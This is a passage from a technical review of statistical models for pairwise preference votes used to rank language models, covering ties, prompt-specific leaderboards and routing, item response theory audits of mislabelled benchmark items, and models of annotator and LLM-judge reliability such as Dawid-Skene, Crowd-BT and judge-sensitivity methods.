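|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 (hard) | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Easy tasks produce many ties, as Tang and colleagues found, but so do hard ones, and the overall tie rate is 79% in both cases. A high tie rate could therefore suggest that a task is either very easy or very hard, without showing which. In the real votes, however, the queries that GPT-4.1 rated hardest had no clear excess of ties. Perhaps two failed answers usually still differ in ways that voters care about, whereas two correct answers to a trivial question may be nearly identical.

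The study also found almost no link between draws and the closeness of the two ratings. The risk ratio stayed near 1 except among the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. However, the Rao-Kupper model also predicts a nearly flat pattern among closely matched generators, so this is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem. If equally good generators tie 35% of the time, the model predicts a tie rate of 33% at a rating gap of 100 points and 19% at 300 points. The data support letting the tie threshold depend on the prompt, but they do not show that closeness is irrelevant.

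### When prompts favour different generators

A generator may be the best choice for mathematics and a poor one for fiction. The fit term f_gx represents this variation, and it remains in the quality gap because it differs between the two generators. A separate leaderboard for each kind of prompt could estimate it, but narrow categories receive too few votes. For example, queries about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would require collecting around a million votes in total.

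They instead predict the leaderboard from the text of the prompt. They replace the output layer of a small language model with one that produces a score for every generator, then train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 generators. The model receives only the prompt, not the responses, so it estimates each generator's expected performance. Random variation between responses averages out over the many similar prompts in the training data.

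On 41,507 votes held back from training, the best version predicted much better than the average leaderboard, improving on it by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on a coin flip. A single overall rating evidently does little to predict who will win a particular vote. When Frick and colleagues combined the predicted leaderboards for prompts in one category, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the leaderboard computed from actual votes. They could not check the prediction for any single prompt in this way, because that would require many votes on the same prompt.

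Better prediction alone does not prove that prompts change the order of the generators, because a network that had learned only which prompts have low discrimination would also predict better. Routing gives stronger evidence, because if prompts differed only in difficulty and in a positive slope, the same generator would be best on every prompt and no router could beat it. In January 2025 the team entered several routers in Arena as if they were ordinary models, each sending every prompt to the generator with the highest predicted score. The best router scored 1,389, against 1,364 for the strongest single generator in its pool, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two.

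The routing matched the models' known strengths, with many mathematics prompts going to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to a Gemini model. A router also beat every generator in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers. So the differences in how well generators suit particular prompts affect correctness as well as voters' preferences.

Other work on Arena data also finds that the order of generators changes with the prompt. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found sharp differences between categories, notably in data processing and mathematics, and unstable rankings on politically contested prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues, using about 55,000 votes, add confidence sets for each generator's rank on a given kind of prompt. In an example with five older generators, the estimated order changed with prompt length. For long prompts, the confidence sets were so wide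 that the data no longer supported an ordering among several of the five. Their model uses a weighted sum of chosen features, which is cruder than a network that takes the whole prompt as input, but the confidence sets show when an apparent change in rank may be noise.

### Fixing a common scale for all prompts

None of these models recovers b_x from ordinary votes, because a shift shared by all generators still cancels. Estimating difficulty requires an anchor, an observation that depends on the level of quality and not just on the gap between responses. For example, if people score each answer separately from 0 to 10, a hard prompt will lower the scores, and Maia Polo and colleagues note that estimates then become comparable across prompts. Pass-or-fail tests serve the same purpose for code.

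Arena's ballot contains an anchor of its own, because voters can choose "both bad" instead of an ordinary tie. In one version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard, Frick and colleagues imagine a bad competitor with a fixed score of 0. The chance of a "both bad" vote is then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

where θ_A and θ_B are the generators' scores on the prompt. If both scores are 2, the chance is 6%. If both are −1, it is 58%, even though the gap is zero in each case. This identifies the level of quality as long as voters mean the same thing by "bad" on every prompt. If they are more forgiving when they have asked something hard, the model will underestimate the difficulty.

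Another possibility is to compare responses to different prompts. Suppose that generator A answers prompt x and generator B answers prompt z. Leaving fit and random variation aside, the quality gap is

(m_A − b_x) − (m_B − b_z) = (m_A − m_B) + (b_z − b_x)

When both responses come from the same generator, only the difference in difficulty between their prompts remains. Enough of these comparisons would put every prompt on one scale, provided they link all the prompts directly or through other prompts.

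Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend such cross-prompt comparisons for another reason. They prove that, when response qualities on each prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected quality gap is at least as large between prompts as within one. This is because some prompts get better answers than others, which adds to the random variation among responses to the same prompt. Wider gaps are easier to judge, so more labels are correct. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with slope 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that 67.5% of same-prompt labels then favour the better response. If the average quality per prompt also has a standard deviation of 1, 72.5% of cross-prompt labels do.

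The experiments used six language models, two datasets and 40,000 labels per run. Each trained reward model picked the best of many answers to the same prompt, and those trained on cross-prompt labels picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt labels. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and it mostly vanished when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten responses. Pairs drawn at random were almost as close in quality as the deliberately similar ones, so ordinary datasets might benefit from cross-prompt labels.

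The result is a little surprising, because the gaps are wider due to differences between prompts, which are irrelevant to choosing among answers to one prompt. The reward models must have learned something from the cross-prompt labels that also helps with that choice.

It is doubtful that human annotators could provide such cross-prompt labels. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators with existing reward models, which can score any response and therefore compare any two. A person asked whether a decent proof is better than a charming birthday greeting may have no stable answer, or may choose the topic they care about more, in which case the vote would measure the prompt's appeal as well as the response's quality. The simulated annotators may be unreliable too, because reward models are usually trained on same-prompt votes, which don't determine how scores compare across prompts. An experiment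 with people would first have to check whether annotators agree with one another on such comparisons and give the same answers when asked again.

### Telling hard items from wrong labels

Benchmarks for judges and reward models include a reference label that records which response in a pair is supposed to be better. A judge passes the item by choosing that response, so difficulty can be estimated again. However, this is the difficulty of judging the pair, which may be very different from the difficulty of answering the prompt, since two answers to an easy question can be very hard to tell apart.

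Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this set-up to look for wrong labels. They collected the choices of 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four of the benchmarks consist of preference items, and three contain multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics. Their statistical model adds a floor c_j and a ceiling u_j to the two-parameter logistic model:

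P(model i picks the reference answer on item j) = c_j + (u_j − c_j) σ(a_j (s_i − b_j))

Here s_i is the model's ability across all the benchmarks. The ceiling is the rate at which an arbitrarily strong model would agree with the reference. Three kinds of item, which can all have the same average score, then produce different curves:

- On a hard item with a correct label, weak models guess and strong models increasingly choose the reference answer, so the ceiling is near 1.
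- On an ambiguous item, even strong models remain divided, because neither answer is clearly better. One such item pairs two programs that filter a list with the same loop.
- On a mislabelled item, agreement with the reference falls as ability rises. In one example, the reference answer on Japanese business etiquette states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Estimating the ceiling directly was unstable, so Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. They ranked items by how much better the second fit explained the answers. Of the 200 highest-ranked items, excluding those that were a matter of taste, 95% were mislabelled. The second fit was better for 874 items, about 5% of those analysed, and 81% of these were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 3% of the remaining items.

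Many errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmarks. The audit flagged 32% of the items in the hardest chat portion of RM-Bench, where the builders had paired a deliberately brief response with a detailed one containing an inserted mistake. Many models evidently scored the detailed response higher despite the mistake, and it is debatable whether they were wrong. Other errors had been copied from older datasets. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The benchmark items may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

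The precision figures need some caution. GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong after reading arguments from other strong models, and the method flags items on which strong models reject the label, so both can make the same mistakes. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but this rules out only the most direct form of circularity. Much of the signal is also available without item response theory. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

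A hard item can also look exactly like a mislabelled one in response data. The audit flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers two independent experts had confirmed. On the six flagged questions, weak models guessed roughly at random while stronger ones converged on the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for human review, not as a correction.

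The method also needs many judges of different ability on every item. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Preference datasets for training usually have far fewer annotations per pair. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five, which is too few to estimate a curve for each pair, so a split vote could come from a hard pair, an ambiguous one or a careless annotator.

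## Annotator reliability: error rates, label flipping and sensitivity

Classical models of examiners and other raters deal mostly with severity, the tendency to give lower marks than others for the same work. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fit a model of this kind to language-model judges that rate single responses on a scale:

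P(rating is at least k) = σ(a(q − c_k))

Here q is the quality of the response and a is the judge's discrimination. The threshold c_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of k or higher, so a strict judge has high thresholds.

An annotator's severity cancels out in a comparison, as prompt difficulty does, because it lowers both responses' ratings equally. A strict annotator who would rate two answers 3 and 2 casts the same vote as a lenient one who would rate them 5 and 4. Severity matters only if annotators can also give an absolute verdict, such as Arena's "both bad".

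Annotators still differ in how often they pick the worse response, and on which pairs. Three families of models describe these errors.

### Error rates without known answers

The oldest family of annotator models comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when the true answer is unknown. Their model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of every possible report for every possible truth. For preference labels, the truth is either "the left response is better" or "the right response is better", so the matrix has two rows and two columns. An annotator who is correct 90% of the time when the left response is better, but only 70% of the time when the right response is better, favours the left response.

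The fitting procedure, which the data-labelling company Toloka describes in the documentation of its own version, alternates between two steps. The first uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be the true one. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate everyone's error rates. Suppose that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, whichever response is better. The first votes for A and the other two vote for B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

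(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so A is the better response with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote two to one.

Annotators' error rates can be estimated from how often they agree, without an answer key. For an annotator who is right with probability p, let u = 2p − 1, which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfection. If two annotators err independently, they agree with probability (1 + u_1 u_2) / 2. The three annotators above have u = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Three agreement rates are enough to solve for the three values of u, apart from an overall sign, because reversing all three annotators' labels would leave the rates unchanged.

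This works only if several annotators judge the same pairs. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so if they share a taste for long answers, their agreement counts as evidence that long answers are better. Finally, it assumes that each annotator has the same error rates on every pair, whether the choice is close or obvious.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues relaxed the last assumption for image labelling in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. Their model, GLAD, sets the log-odds of a correct label equal to α × β, where α is the labeller's expertise and 1/β is the difficulty of the image. On a very hard image, the probability of a correct label approaches 50% for experts and novices alike. A negative α describes a labeller who can tell the categories apart but swaps their labels.

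A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows why difficulty matters. Half of the 1,000 images were easy, and everyone labelled those correctly. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. Bad labellers are right on 77% of all the images, so Dawid-Skene gives their votes a fair amount of weight even on hard images, where they are close to guessing. Whitehill and colleagues give the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but a majority vote of 50 people would then almost never be wrong. A ratio of 1 to 25 would produce a majority-vote error of about 10%, close to the reported 11.2%, so most of the labellers were probably bad ones, by a large margin.

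The gain on real labels was smaller. Twenty online workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 125 photographs, and majority vote matched them on 115. Answering "not genuine" every time would have matched them on 102.

### Flipped votes

Dawid-Skene and GLAD treat each pair as a separate question. A ranking model can use much sparser data, because votes on A against B and on B against C also say something about A against C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, therefore added annotator quality to the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, Crowd-BT, an annotator forms a preference according to Bradley-Terry, reports it honestly with probability η and reports the opposite otherwise:

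P(annotator picks A) = η σ(d) + (1 − η) σ(−d)

With η = 1, this is the ordinary model. With η = 0.5, the probability is 50% whatever the gap, so the votes don't affect the scores. With η = 0, every vote counts in reverse. Chen and colleagues call annotators with η = 0.5 spammers and those with η = 0 malicious, though the malicious group may have misunderstood the instructions.

Flipping need not involve bad intent. The formula is equivalent to

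P(annotator picks A) = 0.5 + (2η − 1)(σ(d) − 0.5)

With η = 0.8, the choice probability keeps 60% of its distance from one half. An annotator who judges 60% of the pairs properly and clicks at random on the other 40% would produce the same choice probabilities.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who cast 4,000 votes on 100 objects. When the annotators reported the true order 91% of the time on average, Crowd-BT put 89.9% of the object pairs in the right order and Bradley-Terry 88.2%. When the average was 50%, with some good annotators and some who usually reversed the order, Crowd-BT got 84.9% right and Bradley-Terry 54.2%. When the average was 33%, Crowd-BT got only 10.9% right, because its initial estimates treated every annotator as honest and it converged on the reversed ranking. Basing the initial estimates on each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers raised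 this to 89.7%.

The test on real data used 12,728 comparisons by 624 people, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Bradley-Terry put 68.2% of the pairs in the same order as the official reading levels, and Crowd-BT put 69.8% in that order. Crowd-BT gave about half of the annotators a reliability of exactly 1, but this is weak evidence that they were perfect because each person cast only 20 votes on average.

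### Sensitivity to the quality gap

The third family gives each annotator a slope, the sensitivity θ:

P(annotator picks A) = σ(θ d)

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu et al., 2019) derives this formula from errors of perception. Each annotator sees the quality of each response plus a random error, and picks the response that looks better. An annotator's errors are scaled by 1/θ, so θ = 0.5 makes them twice as large. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. As with α in GLAD, an annotator with θ = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative θ tends to pick the worse response.

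The two models are closely related. The log-odds of picking the better response are θ times the size of the gap, which is GLAD's formula with that size as β. GLAD estimates a separate β for every pair, but here the gaps must come from one set of scores, so they add up along a chain of comparisons.

Three recent methods use the same formula. *am-ELO* estimates θ for human voters in Arena. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate it for language-model judges and allow only positive values. They argue that flipping describes such judges poorly, because they rarely act against the instructions but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, divide the gap by a parameter σ_k, which is equal to 1/θ. Their method, BT-sigma, also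 replaces the judge's yes-or-no choice with the probability the judge assigns to each response.

All three estimate the scores and sensitivities together by maximum likelihood. In the Elo update, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to A's score was y − p, the result minus its predicted probability. Here it is θ(y − p), so an insensitive annotator's votes barely change the scores. The derivative with respect to θ is d(y − p), so an annotator's votes on clear pairs have the most influence on their estimated sensitivity.

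Ignoring these differences can distort the scores as well as make them less precise. Suppose that half the judges have θ = 2 and the other half choose at random. With a true gap of 1, the better response wins 69% of the votes, and Bradley-Terry estimates a gap of 0.80. With a true gap of 2, it wins 74% and the estimate is 1.05, but two gaps of 0.80 should add up to 1.60. No set of scores fits both results, and more votes would not help. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as votes accumulated, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The intervals from the model with sensitivities continued to contain the true scores close to 95% of the time.

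### Careless or undiscerning

Label flipping and low sensitivity have different effects on pairs where one response is clearly better. The table gives the probability of picking the better response for three annotators: one who follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one who reports honestly 80% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5.

| Quality gap | Ordinary model | 80% honest reports | Sensitivity 0.5 |
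|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

As the gap grows from 3 to 6, the flipping annotator's accuracy rises only from 77% to 80%, because careless clicks happen at any gap. The insensitive annotator's accuracy rises from 82% to 95%, because very large differences are easy to see even with poor judgment. The two are nearly indistinguishable on closer pairs. Even with known gaps, telling them apart reliably would take about 7,000 votes at a gap of 1, but only about 40 at a gap of 6.

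Choosing the wrong model can understate a good annotator's reliability. For example, an annotator with a sensitivity of 1 might judge 20 pairs with a gap of 6 and misclick once. A 95% success rate at that gap implies a sensitivity of 0.49, so one misclick roughly halves the estimate. A flipping model would estimate that the same person votes honestly about 95% of the time and still treat their votes on close pairs as reliable. However, it would give too much weight to votes on close pairs from an annotator who sees only large differences.

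The difference seems to matter less for the final ranking. Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators, three very sensitive and six close to guessing, who compared 20 items. The plain model reached a rank correlation of 0.879 with the true order, compared with 0.962 for Crowd-BT and 0.964 for the sensitivity model. Crowd-BT did almost as well as the sensitivity model even though the votes were generated from the latter. Most of the improvement from both methods came from giving little weight to the six poor annotators.

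Real data do not clearly favour either model. On the reading-level comparisons, Chen and colleagues also tried an earlier sensitivity model, which gives each annotator a separate noise level but does not allow for reversal. It put 68.6% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 69.8% for Crowd-BT. Jin and colleagues later reported that their own sensitivity model beat the existing methods on almost the same data. People doing paid piecework may well be both careless and undiscerning. A curve with both a slope and a ceiling, like the one Land and Bikel fitted to benchmark items, could describe both faults if each annotator had judged enough clear pairs to estimate two parameters.

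### Small gains on real votes

*am-ELO* tested its sensitivities on votes from Arena's early months in 2023. Dropping annotators with fewer than 50 votes left 42 annotators, 20 generators and 4,321 votes, about 103 per annotator. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen win a higher predicted chance of winning than a randomly chosen loss. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

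| Method | AUC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.7492 ± 0.0068 | 0.1238 ± 0.0031 |
| Maximum likelihood, no annotator terms | 0.7503 ± 0.0066 | 0.1234 ± 0.0029 |
| Maximum likelihood with sensitivities | 0.7581 ± 0.0067 | 0.1208 ± 0.0034 |

The sensitivities raised the AUC by 0.0078, little more than the reported spread of a single figure, and reduced the squared error by 2%. A large improvement in AUC was unlikely because a positive θ makes a prediction more or less confident but cannot change which generator the model predicts will win. The estimates of θ may also reflect the prompts, since Arena's visitors write their own. A visitor who asks for birthday greetings may get a low θ because the answers hardly differ.

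The results were much stronger when the experimenters corrupted the votes of up to half of the annotators. They turned every vote into a tie, swapped winners and losers, made a "random" change, or used a mixture of these. The ties hardly affected any ranking. With the other changes, the disagreement between the method's rankings with and without corruption was 30% of the level under the two other methods. The method also identified the corrupted annotators with an F1 score of 90%, or up to 95% with a slightly higher cut-off for θ. The F1 score combines the share of flagged annotators who were corrupted with the share of corrupted annotators who were flagged.

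These corruptions were easy to detect. Even the "random" one was a weaker form of reversal that pushes θ below zero, because it turned a win for A into a tie or a win for B, with 50% probability each, and never kept the original winner. An annotator who actually clicks at random agrees with the ranking about half the time and has a true θ of zero. With around 100 votes, their estimated θ could easily fall on either side of zero, close to the estimates for honest but insensitive annotators.

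BT-sigma also produced a small gain on real data. Qian and colleagues had eight small open-weight language models compare summaries of 100 news articles from SummEval, a dataset in which people scored 16 machine-written summaries of each article. They measured the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the human scores, averaged over coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance and multiplied by 100. BT-sigma reached 50.50, against 49.40 for soft Bradley-Terry, which uses the same probabilities but treats all judges alike. Crowd-BT reached 48.35.

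Most of the 1.1-point gain came from coherence, where the correlation rose from 53.94 to 57.38. The correlation also rose by about one point on relevance, barely changed on fluency and fell slightly on factual consistency. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 50.40. Weighting the eight judges by reliability therefore gave almost the same result as using the best one, although identifying the best judge would require human scores.

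BT-sigma's lead over Crowd-BT came from using the judges' probabilities instead of only their yes-or-no choices, so it does not show that sensitivity is the better description of these judges. When Qian and colleagues also ran BT-sigma on yes-or-no choices, its average over the four aspects was 48.31, practically the same as Crowd-BT's.

A drawback of using probabilities is that a judge can get a higher sensitivity just by reporting more extreme ones. If two judges prefer the same response in every pair, but one always reports 60% and the other 90%, their log-odds are 0.41 and 2.20. The second judge then gets a sensitivity more than five times as high, although its choices are no better. With yes-or-no votes, an annotator can get a high sensitivity only by making consistent choices.

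Judges can differ greatly in sensitivity, and weighting them matters more when they do. Xu and colleagues pooled six judges they considered weak with two they considered strong. The estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two generators differed by 1 on the model's quality scale, the first judge would choose the better one 51% of the time and the second 97%. Adding sensitivities to the model raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from applying the same weighted method to all the data, which favours the weighted result.

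In a more independent test, Xu and colleagues had ten judges compare responses from 20 older generators in Arena data, then checked the resulting rankings against one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 without sensitivities and 0.996 with them. For 20 generators, a correlation of 0.996 is equivalent to three swaps between neighbours. The ranking without sensitivities was already close, but it put GPT-4 third, behind two Claude models, while the ranking with them put it first.

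### Judges that change with the wording

Using a single θ per judge means assuming that the judge behaves the same way throughout. A language model's behaviour could depend on the exact wording of its instructions. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges with the original version of each prompt and three variants, which had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The judges rated single responses rather than comparing pairs. The fitted model had separate discrimination and thresholds for each version, but the same underlying quality for each response across all four.

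Choi and colleagues used two measures. The first, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They required at least 0.7. The second is how much the spread of estimated quality among responses with the same rating varies between the four wordings, as a fraction of the average spread. They accepted values up to 0.10. It can miss some problems, because four equally noisy wordings would produce a low value.

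No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, where the variation between wordings was only 0.05 or 0.06, but the variation was 0.29 on coherence. For GPT-4o-mini, it reached 0.60 on fluency. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a chatbot's reply sounded, they reduced the variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the reasoning increased the variation from 0.21 to 0.47.

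If a new wording only made a judge stricter, its comparisons would not change, because severity cancels between the two responses. A change in discrimination would still affect them. A developer who edits a judge's prompt partway through collecting labels may therefore need separate θ values for the votes before and after the edit.

### Consistency is not correctness

None of these sensitivities measures an annotator against the truth. *am-ELO* proves that if two annotators judge the same pairs, the one with the higher θ agrees more with the overall ranking, which is itself derived from the votes. Xu and colleagues state that their parameter does not measure objective correctness.

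Suppose nine of ten annotators nearly always pick the longer response, while the tenth checks the facts and always picks the more accurate one. Suppose also that the longer response is more accurate in half of the pairs. The fitted scores will then mostly follow length, and the nine will get high sensitivities (θ). The tenth agrees with the ranking only half the time and gets a θ near zero, like someone who clicks at random. If the longer response is more accurate in only 30% of the pairs, the tenth annotator's θ becomes negative, and the model reverses the votes of the only annotator who checks the facts. Annotators who simply want something different from a response can also get a θ that is near zero or negative.

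Qian and colleagues point out that BT-sigma gives more weight to internally consistent judges, so a consistent minority can gain influence even if it disagrees with the other judges. They also acknowledge that if most judges share a consistent bias, such as a preference for long responses, the bias may survive in the final ranking. Without known answers, there is no way to tell a biased majority from a correct minority.

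Across the eight judges, the correlation between 1/σ_k and freedom from preference cycles was about 0.90. Both quantities come from the same comparisons, and a single ranking cannot reproduce a cycle, so this mainly confirms that 1/σ_k measures consistency. The correlation between 1/σ_k and how well each judge matched the human scores was lower, at 0.72. With only eight judges, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.95.

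Choi and colleagues found an extreme case of the same problem in judges that rate generated and edited images. Marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest of any task they tested, but the correlation between the judges' ratings and people's was close to zero. The judges consistently measured something, but apparently not what people meant by quality.

This makes it risky to pay annotators in proportion to their sensitivity θ, as *am-ELO* suggests platforms could do. Annotators would then earn more by guessing what the majority will prefer, and a specialist who notices an error that most people miss would earn less.

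Pairs with known answers can anchor the estimates to the truth, as five did in Chen and colleagues' simulation, but these pairs have to be chosen with likely biases in mind. If the correct response is also the longer one in every such pair, the nine annotators who pick the longer response will score as well as the one who checks the facts.

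## Disagreement that is not noise

A sensitivity model has only one ranking, so it gives a low θ to annotators who disagree with that ranking because they know something others don't or want something different. Even if they disagree on only a few pairs, their votes count for less on every pair, including the ones they understand best.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, allow each judge a different ranking. Their model, HJA, adds a second term to the log-odds that judge k prefers i to j:

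log-odds = θ_k (s_i − s_j) + u_k (v_i − v_j)

The first term is the sensitivity model, where s is the consensus score. In the second term, v_i is how much of some trait response i has, and u_k is how much more judge k likes that trait than the other judges do. The model estimates the trait from the votes, without a label for it, and can include several traits.

Many ways of splitting the log-odds between the two terms would fit the same votes, so HJA fixes one by convention. The sensitivities average 1, the u_k sum to zero, and v is orthogonal to s (the products s_i v_i sum to zero). The consensus score s_i is then the average of the judges' own scores for i. Each θ_k measures how strongly judge k's scores follow that average, and the second term is the remainder.

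### One expert and two generalists

Yu and colleagues give an example in which one coding expert and two generalists judge three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's scores | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's remainder | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
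| Each generalist's remainder | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The probability of preferring A to B is σ(0.5), or 62%, for the expert and σ(−1.75), or 15%, for each generalist. If all three vote equally often, A wins only 31% of the votes against B, and a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. The standard error of that win rate is about 5 percentage points after 100 votes and 0.5 after 10,000, so more votes only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

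Adding a sensitivity θ for each judge doesn't help. With the scores held at the generalists' values, the expert's votes fit best with a θ of about 0.38, compared with 1 for each generalist. Yet the expert can tell good answers from bad ones, and prefers A to C 92% of the time. In HJA, all three judges have a θ of 1, and the remainder captures the expert's higher opinion of A.

HJA's consensus still ranks B above A. The votes show that one judge differs from the other two, but not whether that judge is an expert or just likes terse answers. An analyst who wants the correct answer to rank higher has to know which judge is the expert.

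### How much the second term adds

In a simulation, nine judges compared 12 generators on coding tasks (65%) and mathematics tasks (35%). Three judges could assess only coding and six only mathematics, and their votes on the other type of task were close to random. Generator A was better at coding and B at mathematics. A should have ranked higher because most tasks were coding and its lead there was larger, but it won only 49% of the votes against B because most judges could assess only mathematics. HJA was not given the task types, yet it ranked A above B in 48 of 50 runs. The sensitivity-only model did so in 35 runs and the pooled model in none.

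HJA succeeds here partly because it averages the judges' log-odds rather than their votes. A coding judge picks A about 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.55), and a mathematics judge about 33% of the time (−0.73). The average of the nine log-odds is just above zero, even though slightly more than half of the votes go to B. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to judges with strong preferences, who happened to be the right ones to favour in this case.

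The real data came from language-model judges, which each cast roughly 500 to 2,000 votes, far more than most human annotators do. Yu and colleagues measured how often each method correctly predicted held-out votes. In a separate stress test, they added a biased source that cast about as many votes as all the other judges together and always preferred generators from the bottom third of HJA's original ranking to the rest. The last three columns show the rank correlation between each method's rankings before and after adding this source.

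| Dataset | Accuracy: HJA | Sensitivity-only | Pooled | Stress test: HJA | Sensitivity-only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| In-house data on recent models | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Positive sensitivities cannot change the predicted winner, so they barely improve accuracy over pooling. HJA can predict different winners for different judges, so its lead of six to eight points on the three public datasets shows that these judges disagree in stable, predictable ways. It doesn't show that HJA's consensus is closer to the truth, since the test only measures how well HJA predicts each judge's choices.

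The stress test badly distorted every method's ranking. HJA did best on the three public datasets, although its result on UltraFeedback varied widely between runs. On the in-house data, all three rankings partly reversed. HJA's consensus gives each judge equal weight, regardless of how many votes they cast. But a source whose votes never vary has extreme log-odds, so it probably still dominated the average.

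One unusual judge can also distort the estimates for the others. GLM-4.5-Air had the highest sensitivity and an unusually large remainder. With it on the panel, another judge, Llama-4-Scout, looked almost random on MT-Bench and UltraFeedback. After Yu and colleagues removed GLM-4.5-Air, Llama-4-Scout appeared moderately sensitive.

### When a majority should decide

Whether a minority's votes are errors depends partly on what the votes are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

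When annotators stand in for the designers' judgment, disagreement is noise, and designers can check annotators against their own labels. Disagreement is also noise when votes are evidence about objective facts, where a majority of independent annotators is likely to be right if each is right more often than not. The two generalists fail that condition, as they choose the correct answer over the faulty one only 15% of the time. If the votes are evidence about community standards, the split itself should be recorded. If annotators are representatives with authority, the question is how to settle their disputes fairly. Coyne concludes that agreement statistics make sense for the designers' judgment and for objective facts, but not for community standards or authority. The same reasoning applies to sensitivities, which are also higher for annotators who agree with the others.

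Agreement varies with the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. This fits the idea that taste matters more in the arts, but the experts were far from unanimous even on law.

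### How pooling settles disagreements

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a plain reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss resolves disagreements by ranking responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates. The result assumes unlimited votes, randomly chosen pairs and a separate score for each response.

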